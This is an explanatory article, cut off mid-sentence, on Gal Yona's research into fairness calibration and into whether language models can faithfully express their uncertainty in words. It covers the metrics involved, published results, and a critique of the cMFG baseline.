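# Gal Yona on whether language models can faithfully express their uncertainty

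## Who is Gal Yona, and what did she work on before faithful uncertainty?

Gal Yona is a computer scientist at Google Research in Tel Aviv. Her recent work asks whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can express in ordinary words how sure it is of an answer, so that a guess reads as a guess. In *Beyond Factuality*, a keynote talk at a workshop on uncertainty in language processing, Yona (2025) compared the familiar rule against incorrect statements with her own rule, "Don't say decisively things you are not sure about". She pointed out that a model could in principle follow her rule without having the right answer. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), chatbots may make fewer errors than they did, but they state the remaining ones in polished, very confident prose, and people who trust the tools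 are less likely to catch them.

Yona trained in the theory of algorithmic fairness. Google Research describes her doctorate at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel as "developing definitions and algorithms for preventing discrimination in machine learning models". On her student homepage, Yona names Guy Rothblum as her adviser and lists a first degree in mathematics and economics from the Hebrew University, machine learning work at the digital-forensics company Cellebrite, and a master's degree from Weizmann. She interned with Cynthia Dwork at Microsoft Research in 2019 and with Amir Globerson at Google Research in 2021. Her papers from those years run from 2018 to 2023. The first was on metric fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. In *Malign Overfitting* (2023), Wald, Yona and colleagues proved that fitting the training data perfectly can rule out predictions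 that hold up when the setting changes.

In the description of her doctorate, "discrimination" means unfair treatment of people. Her later papers use the word as it is used in the study of confidence scores, where it means the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Decoding uses these probabilities to generate text one token at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. Because sampling can produce different answers to the same question, the model can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers. *Forking Fast* (Geiger, 2026) applies this view to models that write out a chain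 of reasoning before answering. Rerunning such a model many times reveals stable patterns in where its reasoning may lead, but this takes a lot of computation, so Geiger offers a statistical method for estimating the patterns from fewer reruns.

In an example from Yona's keynote, a model describing Mark Bils, a macroeconomist at the University of Rochester, gave his date of birth as March 22, 1958. When asked directly "When was Mark Bils born?", it answered May 15, 1958 in one run and April 27, 1958 in another. The year stayed the same, but the day and month changed. A model's intrinsic confidence is how consistently it gives the same answer over many such runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring it doesn't require knowing Bils's real birthday.

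Developers first pre-train these models on a very large body of text, then post-train them using examples and ratings of good responses to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In Yona's account, pre-training mostly determines which questions a model could answer correctly, and post-training mostly determines which ones it attempts. People commonly call a false answer a "hallucination". In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) focus on statements that are false about the world rather than ones that contradict a text the model was working from, and they propose keeping the word for errors made with confidence.

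### Calibration and discrimination

A system can give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Scores can be calibrated without discriminating, as Yona and colleagues show with a simple example. A system that scores every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

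The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The constant 0.6 produces nothing but ties, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. (Her 2026 argument against aiming for zero errors leans heavily on this gap.)

### Multicalibration

A constant 60% prediction can also harm the people it is about. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% would repay, and in the second 40% would, but the bank's software gives everyone a 60% chance. The software is calibrated overall, because 60% of all applicants would repay, but its score is 20 points too low for the first group and 20 points too high for the second. If the bank lends only to applicants who score above 70%, it turns away the entire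 first group, even though 80% of them would repay.

Checking the two groups separately fixes this case, but only if someone thought to check those two groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They saw that when only a few large groups are checked, the same problem can occur within each one. A lender can give every member of a disadvantaged group that group's average as a score, which is calibrated for the group but hurts its creditworthy members. Demanding accuracy for every conceivable subgroup would amount to demanding perfect prediction, which no small sample can support. As a compromise, they proposed protecting every group that a computation of limited complexity could identify from the data.

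Formally, let $p^*_i$ be the true probability of the outcome for person $i$, and $p_i$ the prediction. For a group $S$, let $S_v$ be those members whose prediction is $v$. The predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if there is a subset $S' \subseteq S$ containing at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the group such that, for every value $v$,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S_v \cap S'}\,[\,p_i - p^*_i\,]\,\right| \le \alpha .$$

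A predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups if this holds for every $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$. The groups may overlap, so one applicant can count as a woman, as a person over sixty and as a woman over sixty. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the bank's two groups, the constant 60% predictor fails, but a predictor that gives 80% to one group and 40% to the other passes. The second predictor also discriminates better, with an AUROC of about 0.71.

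The learning procedure repeatedly searches for a group in $\mathcal{C}$ and a prediction value at which the average outcome differs from the prediction, then shifts those predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it stops after a bounded number of corrections. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups, however complicated the real probabilities are, and multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. The search can be slow, and the researchers showed that in the worst case it is as hard as a notoriously difficult learning problem.

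Multicalibration can conflict with another fairness criterion, which requires equal error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts the weather a year ahead, giving each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The predicted rates were exactly right, but the sunny days in the first city had been given an 80% chance of rain, compared with 20% for those in the second. The researchers don't consider this unfair, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. But they acknowledge that when data reflect the effects of past injustice, such as lower salaries, accurate predictions reproduce those effects and may need deliberate correction.

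Yona was not among the originators, though her adviser Rothblum was. She worked with him and with medical researchers on a 2020 study of calibration in subpopulations. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* reports that the study covered two medical risk scores, with data on more than a million patients for each. The researchers used 70% of the patients to recalibrate each score for groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They tested the recalibrated scores on the other 30%, but these patients came from the same health organisation, so the study did not show how well the method would work at other hospitals.

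### Outcome indistinguishability

Her best-known theoretical work from this period is *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), written with Dwork, Kim and two others. It takes up an older question about what a 70% chance of surviving five years means for a single patient, who either survives or doesn't, and only once. Its answer, borrowed from cryptography, is that a predictor is good enough if no test in some chosen family can distinguish outcomes simulated from its probabilities from real ones.

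Pick a person $i$ at random. Then take either the real outcome $o^*_i$, or a simulated outcome $\tilde{o}_i$ from a coin that comes up 1 with probability $p_i$. A test $A$ receives the person and the outcome, perhaps with some access to the predictor $p$, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a family of tests $\mathcal{A}$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$

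$$\left|\,\Pr[A(i, o^*_i; p) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i; p) = 1]\,\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

A predictor passes a test if the test outputs 1 about equally often on real and simulated data. In the bank example, one test outputs 1 when the applicant belongs to the first group and repaid. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on real data and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on data simulated from the constant 60% prediction. The gap is 0.10, so the constant predictor fails for any tolerance below that.

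The definition's strictness depends on what the tests may use. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival, and they distinguish four levels of access to the program. In the table, $s$ is the circuit size of the tests, $q$ is the number of queries a test may make, and $d$ is the length of a patient's record.

| Level | What the board may use | Size of predictor that suffices |
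|---|---|---|
| No access | Patients and outcomes only | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for each sampled patient | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other patient the board asks about | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | The program's full code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$, for tests of polynomial size |

Sample access is the level that matches multicalibration, because each condition implies the other for closely related families of tests and groups. A test that is given the prediction can check whether people in group $S$ with prediction $v$ had the outcome at a rate of about $v$, which is the calibration condition. Without the predictions, a test can check only whether a group's average is right, which corresponds to a weaker property called multi-accuracy. If everyone's true probability is one half, a predictor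 that gives 1 to half the people and 0 to the rest is right on average but badly calibrated.

The upper levels require much more computation. Dwork and colleagues proved that for some worlds no efficient predictor exists, even when every test runs quickly. The proof works for oracle access and therefore for code access too. It assumes that counting cliques of $k$ points in a network of $n$ points takes time that grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, where a clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. Under that assumption, no fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the predictor. A second proof needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, roughly that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve everything solvable with a modest amount of memory. Its result is weaker because the tolerance has to be much finer and the real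 outcomes are hard to generate.

The proof uses the predictor to do the auditors' calculations. It splits the population into blocks, and the real outcomes in each block follow a function that is harder to compute than the one in the block before. One test checks the first block directly. The test for the second block breaks the harder calculation into pieces of the easier kind and gets those pieces by querying the predictor about people in the first block. Tests for later blocks work the same way, each using the predictions for the block before. Each test takes little computation, but a predictor that passes them all must compute the hardest function.

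Dwork and colleagues concluded from this that if courts use risk scores, auditors need at least the right to query the program, because past predictions alone support much weaker tests. They also made clear that a predictor can satisfy the definition and still be far from the truth. If half the population is certain to have the outcome, half is certain not to, and no efficient computation can tell the halves apart, then a predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half passes every efficient test. Other theorists have since built on the framework. For example, *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how much data a learner needs to satisfy the no-access version.

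### Contrastive input decoding

Yona was working with language data by 2022. That year, Yona, Amir Feder and Itay Laish wrote a workshop paper, listed by Google Research, on measuring the confidence of text classifiers. Engineers usually treat the probability of the top category as the classifier's confidence. Measures that also used the other probabilities did better, especially when the researchers used the classifier's scores without adjusting them.

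Her move to text generation came during an internship at Google, while she was still at Weizmann. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, wanted to know how a small change in a prompt, such as "his" to "her", alters what a model writes. Comparing the likeliest continuations may show nothing, since a model can treat two prompts differently and still rank the same continuation first. Their method generates text that is likely after one prompt and unlikely after the other. At each step it takes the probability of every candidate token $w$ after the prompt $x$ and after the contrasting prompt $x'$, with the text generated so far appended to both, and calls the difference $\Delta(w)$. It then reweights the ordinary probabilities,

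$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} \, p(w \mid x),$$

and picks the next token from the result. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. A token with probability 0.3 after one prompt and 0.1 after the other gets a factor of about 2.7 at $\lambda = 5$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 50$, while a token equally likely after both keeps a factor of 1.

In one of their prompts, an aspiring doctor failed "her" or "his" final interview for a hospital residency, and the model had to give the reason. Under greedy decoding, Google's flan-T5-large gave nervousness as the reason for both. At $\lambda = 50$, it gave the wrong outfit as the woman's reason and a lack of the required skills and experience as the man's. In a larger test, the researchers swapped common American, Mexican and Egyptian names in sentences about failed job interviews, and raters judged whether the reasons involved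 things like origin, religion or appearance. OpenAI's GPT2-large produced biased reasons even under greedy decoding. Flan-T5-large's continuations were similar across groups without the contrast, but adding it brought out stereotypes about Egyptian men, including an unresolved legal issue and an immigrant's accent.

Both models are old and have fewer than 800 million parameters, so the findings are weak evidence about the systems people use today. Even with those two models, ordinary use would seldom produce a continuation like those at $\lambda = 50$. Such a continuation is evidence of a difference somewhere in the distribution, but not of how often a user would encounter it.

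Roee Aharoni, a coauthor of that paper, also joined Yona and Mor Geva on the 2024 work that defined faithful uncertainty. In her keynote, Yona said that a companion project with the same two coauthors, on how detailed an answer should be, grew out of noticing that models tended to give a full date of birth for obscure people despite considerable uncertainty about the day.

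## What does it mean for a model to express its uncertainty faithfully, and did models do so in 2024?

Testing a model against Yona's rule requires measuring how sure its answer sounds and how sure the model is. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines both measures, combines them into one score and applies it to five leading models of the time. The models did badly, and a flaw in how the paper averages the scores makes some of them look better than they should.

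### From an answer to a score

The method first splits a response into claims. For example, a model asked about Barack Obama might call him an American politician and add, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." This response makes two claims, and only the second is hedged, meaning that it includes a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "I think".

Each claim then gets a score for decisiveness, which is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging only by its wording. For a claim $A$ in a response $R$ to a question $Q$,

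$$\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q].$$

Earlier researchers had recorded only whether a claim was hedged, which put "I'm almost sure" in the same class as "I have no idea". Yona and colleagues used numerical scores, which can separate the two. They showed a judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, a few scored examples and then had it assign the scores. In one example, an answer about a television episode opens with "I think" and scores 0.8. In another, the answer leaves open which of two episodes is right, and each gets 0.5.

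To measure intrinsic confidence, the researchers put the same question to the model another $k = 20$ times, sampling a fresh answer each time. The judge model decides which of the fresh answers contradict the original claim. If $m$ of the $k$ answers do, the model's confidence in the claim is

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{m}{k}.$$

"Hawaii" and "Honolulu" are different answers to the question of where Obama was born, but they don't contradict each other, so a model that alternates between them counts as confident. An older method would count that model as unsure, because it treats answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. Oddly, under the contradiction test, a model that names a year once and then declines to answer 20 times would get a confidence of 1, because the judge is instructed to treat a fresh answer that avoids the question as "no contradiction".

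The faithfulness of the whole response is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores, taken over all its claims $\mathcal{A}(R)$:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|} \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} \left|\,\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\,\right|.$$

Suppose a model answers "1961" when asked for Obama's year of birth, and 8 of the 20 fresh answers give some other year. Its confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Without a hedge, "1961" has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4 and the answer scores 0.6. If the model adds a hedge that readers take to mean roughly a 60% chance, the gap is about 0 and the score is about 1. If the hedge is so heavy that a reader would give the claim only a 20% chance, the gap is again 0.4, and the answer scores the same as it did with no hedge.

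Because the score averages over claims, safe claims can partly offset a bad one. If the same answer began with the fully confident claim that Obama is an American politician, the average gap would fall to 0.2 and the score would rise to 0.8. This hardly matters in the 2024 experiment, where a typical answer made a single claim.

### Why match the model's own state?

Calibration, the more common requirement, ties the strength of a hedge to how often the model is right. Yona and colleagues gave two reasons for tying it to the model's own confidence instead.

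They argued that calibration suits a classifier because its confidence is tested against the same kind of labels it learned from. A language model learns to predict text, but a calibration test compares its confidence with whether its statements are true. To pass in any useful way, the model has to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, and it is worst at this in the cases where a warning matters most. A model that can't distinguish them would have to hedge everything equally, and its hedges would give the reader no information. By contrast, a model can in principle always access its own consistency.

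The other reason comes from a thought experiment about truthfulness, meaning honestly conveying one's inner state. In it, a model trained on conspiracy forums has absorbed a falsehood and repeats it every time. To be calibrated, the model might have to say "I think A, but I'm really not sure", although its behaviour shows no uncertainty. Yona and colleagues count that as a misrepresentation of the model.

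The example also shows a drawback of their definition, under which the conspiracy model should state the falsehood without hedging and would score a perfect 1 for doing so. A faithful answer indicates whether the model would give the same answer again, which is useful only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct.

Yona and colleagues swap the usual meanings of "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty, which can confuse readers who know the field. Statisticians usually call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric when it lies in the data or the question. The paper's example of aleatoric uncertainty is a model that doesn't know when an airline first served a meal in flight, and its example of epistemic uncertainty is a question about a film's release that could refer to more than one date. The experiments concern missing knowledge, which most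 other papers would call epistemic uncertainty.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers tested the then-current versions of Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five are now several generations old, so the results don't describe today's models.

Half of the questions came from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata that includes many questions about obscure people and works. The researchers kept questions such as who directed a film or where someone was born. The other half came from Natural Questions, a set of queries that real users typed. The researchers removed ambiguous questions from both sets and used 932 from each.

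Yona and colleagues tested each model with four prompts. The first asked for a succinct answer of at most one sentence. The second also told the model to give a less specific answer when unsure of the details. The third asked the model to hedge precisely if it was uncertain. The fourth added four worked examples to the hedging instruction. In two of them a confident model answered without hedging, and in the other two an unsure model hedged. The researchers wrote the hedged examples by hand for each model, to match its measured confidence, and averaged the results over three random selections of examples.

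Simply averaging faithfulness over all the questions would favour confident models. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it can look faithful just by knowing a lot. The paper therefore uses conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, in which every level of confidence counts equally:

$$\mathrm{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{faithfulness} \mid \mathrm{conf} = v\,\right].$$

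In practice, the researchers sorted the answers into ten equal bands of confidence, averaged the faithfulness within each band, and then averaged the bands. These are the scores on PopQA:

| Prompt | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Less specific if unsure | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
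| Hedge, with examples | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

On Natural Questions the plain prompt gave 0.54 to 0.57, and no prompt got any model above 0.59.

None of the models hedged under the plain prompt, although even the most confident one had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. When asked to hedge, the models sometimes did, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge answers that kept changing. Gemini Ultra had the best faithfulness score, 0.70, which fell to 0.53 when the researchers added examples meant to help.

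The hedging prompt could also change the answer. Under the plain prompt, a model said without qualification that Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*. With the hedging examples, it answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam". The models also declined to answer more often when prompted to hedge, on 8% to 10% of questions compared with 1% under the plain prompt, and those questions are excluded from the scores.

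### What does a score of 0.5 mean?

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG. Their explanation, which is only partly right, is that a model gets this score if it always answers decisively or picks its decisiveness at random, since neither strategy depends on its confidence.

Take a model that gives every answer the same decisiveness $d$, whatever its confidence. Because cMFG counts all confidence levels equally, the average gap is the average distance from $d$ to a point chosen uniformly between 0 and 1:

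$$\int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{cMFG} = \frac{1}{2} + d(1-d).$$

A flat answer has $d = 1$ and scores 0.5, as in the paper. But at $d = 0.5$ the score is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the model draws $d$ uniformly at random for each answer, $d(1-d)$ averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the score is about 0.67.

| Strategy that ignores confidence | Average gap | cMFG |
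|---|---|---|
| Always flat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss between decisiveness 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniformly random decisiveness | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always hedging at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

So random decisiveness scores 0.5 only if "random" means a coin toss between total certainty and total doubt. Since $d(1-d)$ is never negative, 0.5 is the lowest score that a strategy unrelated to confidence can get, so a higher score doesn't show that the hedges carry any information.

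Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, list the hedge "likely" as corresponding to a probability of 0.71. A model that put "likely" in front of everything would have a cMFG of about 0.71, slightly above the best result, Gemini Ultra's 0.70. Yona and colleagues' negative conclusion still holds and is, if anything, stronger. Their plot of decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations is better evidence for it. They found only a weak relation there, though they didn't report a coefficient.

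Spearman's rank correlation supplies the missing check. It ranks the answers once by decisiveness and once by confidence, and compares the two orders. It is 1 if they agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. A model that hedges every answer equally can't score well, because its answers have no order by decisiveness. Correlation isn't enough on its own, however. If a model's decisiveness rises only from 0.9 to 1 as its confidence rises from 0 to 1, the ranks agree perfectly, but the model still sounds nearly certain of its least confident answers, and its cMFG is only 0.55.

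Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, reported Spearman correlations beside cMFG but still took 0.5 to be the score of random decisiveness. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, called 0.5 the worst case and equated it with decisiveness that is "completely uncorrelated with confidence". Uncorrelated strategies score no lower than 0.5, but many score higher. In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues correctly wrote that a model hedging uniformly "provides no signal", yet such a model could score up to 0.75 on their own metric.

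In 2026, Gani and colleagues revised the metric to address a different weakness. Some models never use the lower part of the confidence scale, which leaves several of the ten bands empty. If a perfectly faithful model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1, and the six empty bands are filled in at 0.5, the model scores 0.7 when it should score 1. The revised metric, cMFG*, puts the same number of answers in each band, weights each band by its width, and averages only over the range that the model uses.

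This correction doesn't solve the problem of constant hedging, and makes it worse when a model's confidence falls within a narrow range. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that hedges every answer at 0.8 has an average gap of 0.1 and a cMFG* of 0.9. Even a model that never hedges gets 0.8. Scores on the new metric therefore need a baseline calculated for each model's confidence range, and can't be compared with the 2024 figures.

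Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, kept the original cMFG but added a test that avoids the difficulty. They computed the model's average confidence when it uses each hedge, then checked whether these averages differ. A model that uses the same hedge for everything has only one average, so the test finds no differences.

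### How good was the judge?

All these scores also depend on a judge model interpreting hedges as people do. To check this, Yona and colleagues inserted hedges such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and compared the judge's average score for each hedge with a survey of how people understand the same phrases. The two generally agreed. For the confidence score, they labelled 100 examples themselves, and their results had a 0.97 correlation with the judge's.

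The original decisiveness scores matched human ratings poorly. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues put hedges into 300 PopQA answers and compared several judge models and prompts against the same survey. The original scoring setup had a correlation of 0.21 with the human ratings and a rank correlation of 0.06. A revised prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge reached 0.67 and 0.64. Gemini Ultra isn't among the judges they list, so part of the shortfall may come from running the old prompt on a different model. Gani and colleagues later raised the correlation to 0.88 on short answers with a newer judge and another revision of the prompt.

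The finding that models didn't hedge under the plain prompt is reliable, because it is easy to see when an answer contains no hedge. The results for the hedging prompts are less reliable. If the judge scores hedges inaccurately, it adds noise to the decisiveness scores, which makes their relation to confidence look weaker than it is. Judging errors could therefore explain some of the weak relation that the 2024 paper reports.

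### Giving a less specific answer

A model that is unsure of a date can hedge it or give a less specific answer that it is confident in. In her keynote, Yona presented both as ways of fixing a model's answer about when the economist Mark Bils was born. The model could add "I think" and "I'm not sure" to the full date, or say only that he was born in 1958. None of the full dates sampled from the model contradicts "1958", so its confidence in the year is high and it can state the year without hedging.

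Yona, Aharoni and Geva studied this option in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024). The usual tests of factual knowledge couldn't measure it because they compare each answer with a reference at one level of detail. If the answer key has only the full date, "1958" counts as wrong. If the key has both the full date and the year, a model gets no extra credit for giving the day.

Their alternative is GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels", which gives each question a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The researchers took 12,452 questions from an existing set, looked up short descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata, and had Google's PaLM 2-L write the coarser answers. The lists average 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 124 questions, every answer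 was factually correct, but 6% of the cases included an uninformative answer (such as "a music label" when asked which label represents a singer) and 9% had a problem with the order.

Two metrics go with the lists. Accuracy asks whether the model's answer matches anything on the list. Informativeness depends on where the match is. If $i^*$ is the position of the most specific answer that matches,

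$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i^* - 1)},$$

or 0 if nothing matches. The most specific answer always earns 1, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the value drops after that. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for instance, "Essex" would earn 0.61 and "England" 0.37. A reply of "I don't know" earns 0 for informativeness and doesn't count towards accuracy.

To get models to answer at the right level of detail, the researchers proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG. It samples several answers, then asks a language model to state what they have in common, or to reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For example, it should turn "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958" into "1958". With a single sample, DRAG is the same as ordinary decoding. More samples, or more varied ones, tend to make its answers vaguer and safer.

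The paper's headline gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy is the difference between marking the same DRAG answers against only the most specific answer and marking them against the whole list. With ordinary decoding, marking against the whole list adds only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong.

With greedy decoding, the smaller of the two PaLM 2 models in the study got 50% of the questions wrong. Letting it say "I don't know" cut the errors to between 35% and 37%, but it then declined about 20% of the questions. DRAG cut errors by as much while declining only 7%, and 20% of its replies were correct but coarse, compared with about 5% for the other methods. It gave up some precise answers to avoid errors, as roughly 37% of its replies were both correct and fully specific, down from about 45% with greedy decoding. Yona and colleagues report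 that DRAG was more informative overall, but how good this trade is depends on $\lambda$.

They also sorted the questions by how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. When only the most specific answer counted as correct, DRAG's accuracy dropped steeply for obscure subjects. When any answer on the full list counted, it levelled off, which suggests that the model knew something about these subjects, only less precisely. The researchers acknowledge that guessing may explain part of this. A model can often be right by answering "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, but guessing the city is much harder.

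The faithfulness experiment tested the same idea with its "less specific if unsure" prompt, with little success: scores were 0.51 to 0.54. But cMFG would hardly have risen even if the prompt had worked. When a model replaces a doubtful date with a safe year, that question moves into a higher band of confidence, where an unhedged answer is more faithful. However, cMFG gives every band equal weight regardless of how many questions are in it, so a model that never hedges stays at about 0.5 no matter how well it chooses its level of detail.

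## Why ask models for honest uncertainty rather than for no errors?

A model can avoid all false statements by declining every question it isn't certain about, but then it answers very little. In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues argue that developers can't remove the remaining errors without losing many correct answers. They want models to keep giving uncertain answers but to express the uncertainty. Their argument mainly concerns short factual questions with a clear answer, asked of a model that can't look anything up.

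### Two ways to make fewer errors

In her keynote, Yona distinguished between knowing more and knowing where one's knowledge ends. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 60 right. It can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers to 80% by learning 20 more answers. It can also reach 80% without learning any new answers, by declining 25 of the 40 questions it would get wrong, which leaves 60 right out of 75.

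Yona and colleagues believe that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more. They support this with a chart of results on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge that Yona helped build. Most leading models attempted nearly every question and got many wrong. Models that often declined to answer made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, and no model combined few errors with many correct answers. But the chart shows results from a single moment, so it is only indirect evidence of how the models had improved.

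### What does it cost to remove errors?

To decline the right questions, a model needs some signal that its answer would be wrong. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the AUROC of such signals was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in one study, and was 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies in another. The studies date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

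To find out what this range implies, the researchers simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The simulated model gives only answers that score above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off until errors fall from 25% to 5% also discards 52% of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss the "utility tax", and it shrinks as discrimination improves:

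| AUROC of the confidence score | Correct answers lost in cutting errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Under 5% |

At 0.71, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones for every 100 questions. After the cut, 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain, so the model has given up 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model now declines. Of the 41 answers that a user still sees, 12% are wrong. If the 5% limit applied only to those answers, meeting it with the same two distributions would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers instead of 52%.

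### A well-calibrated score can be useless

In an experiment that Yona coauthored, the best-calibrated confidence score turned out to be the least useful. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, started from a common technique for reasoning problems, which samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most frequent final answer. They also had the model rate its confidence $c_i$ in each of the $m$ chains, and gave each chain's vote the weight

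$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}.$$

The answer with the largest total weight wins. When $T$ is very large, this is an ordinary majority vote, and when $T$ is close to 0, the answer from the most confident chain wins.

The researchers compared four ways of obtaining the confidence score, using nine models from 2024 and four sets of reasoning problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and how often the answers were right. The next column shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question. The last column shows how much less sampling the weighted vote needed than a majority vote of equal accuracy.

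| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Sampling saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to a rating of 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues explain the result with an imaginary model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Suppose its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help the model choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

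The experiment is only indirect evidence about the utility tax, because a model deciding whether to decline mainly has to tell easy questions from hard ones. The imaginary model could do that very well. If half its questions were hard, declining those would remove 95% of its errors and only 5% of its correct answers.

### Do the Gemini 4 results weaken the argument?

Newer results challenge the claim that models are poor at separating what they know from what they don't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon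 scored 54 on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

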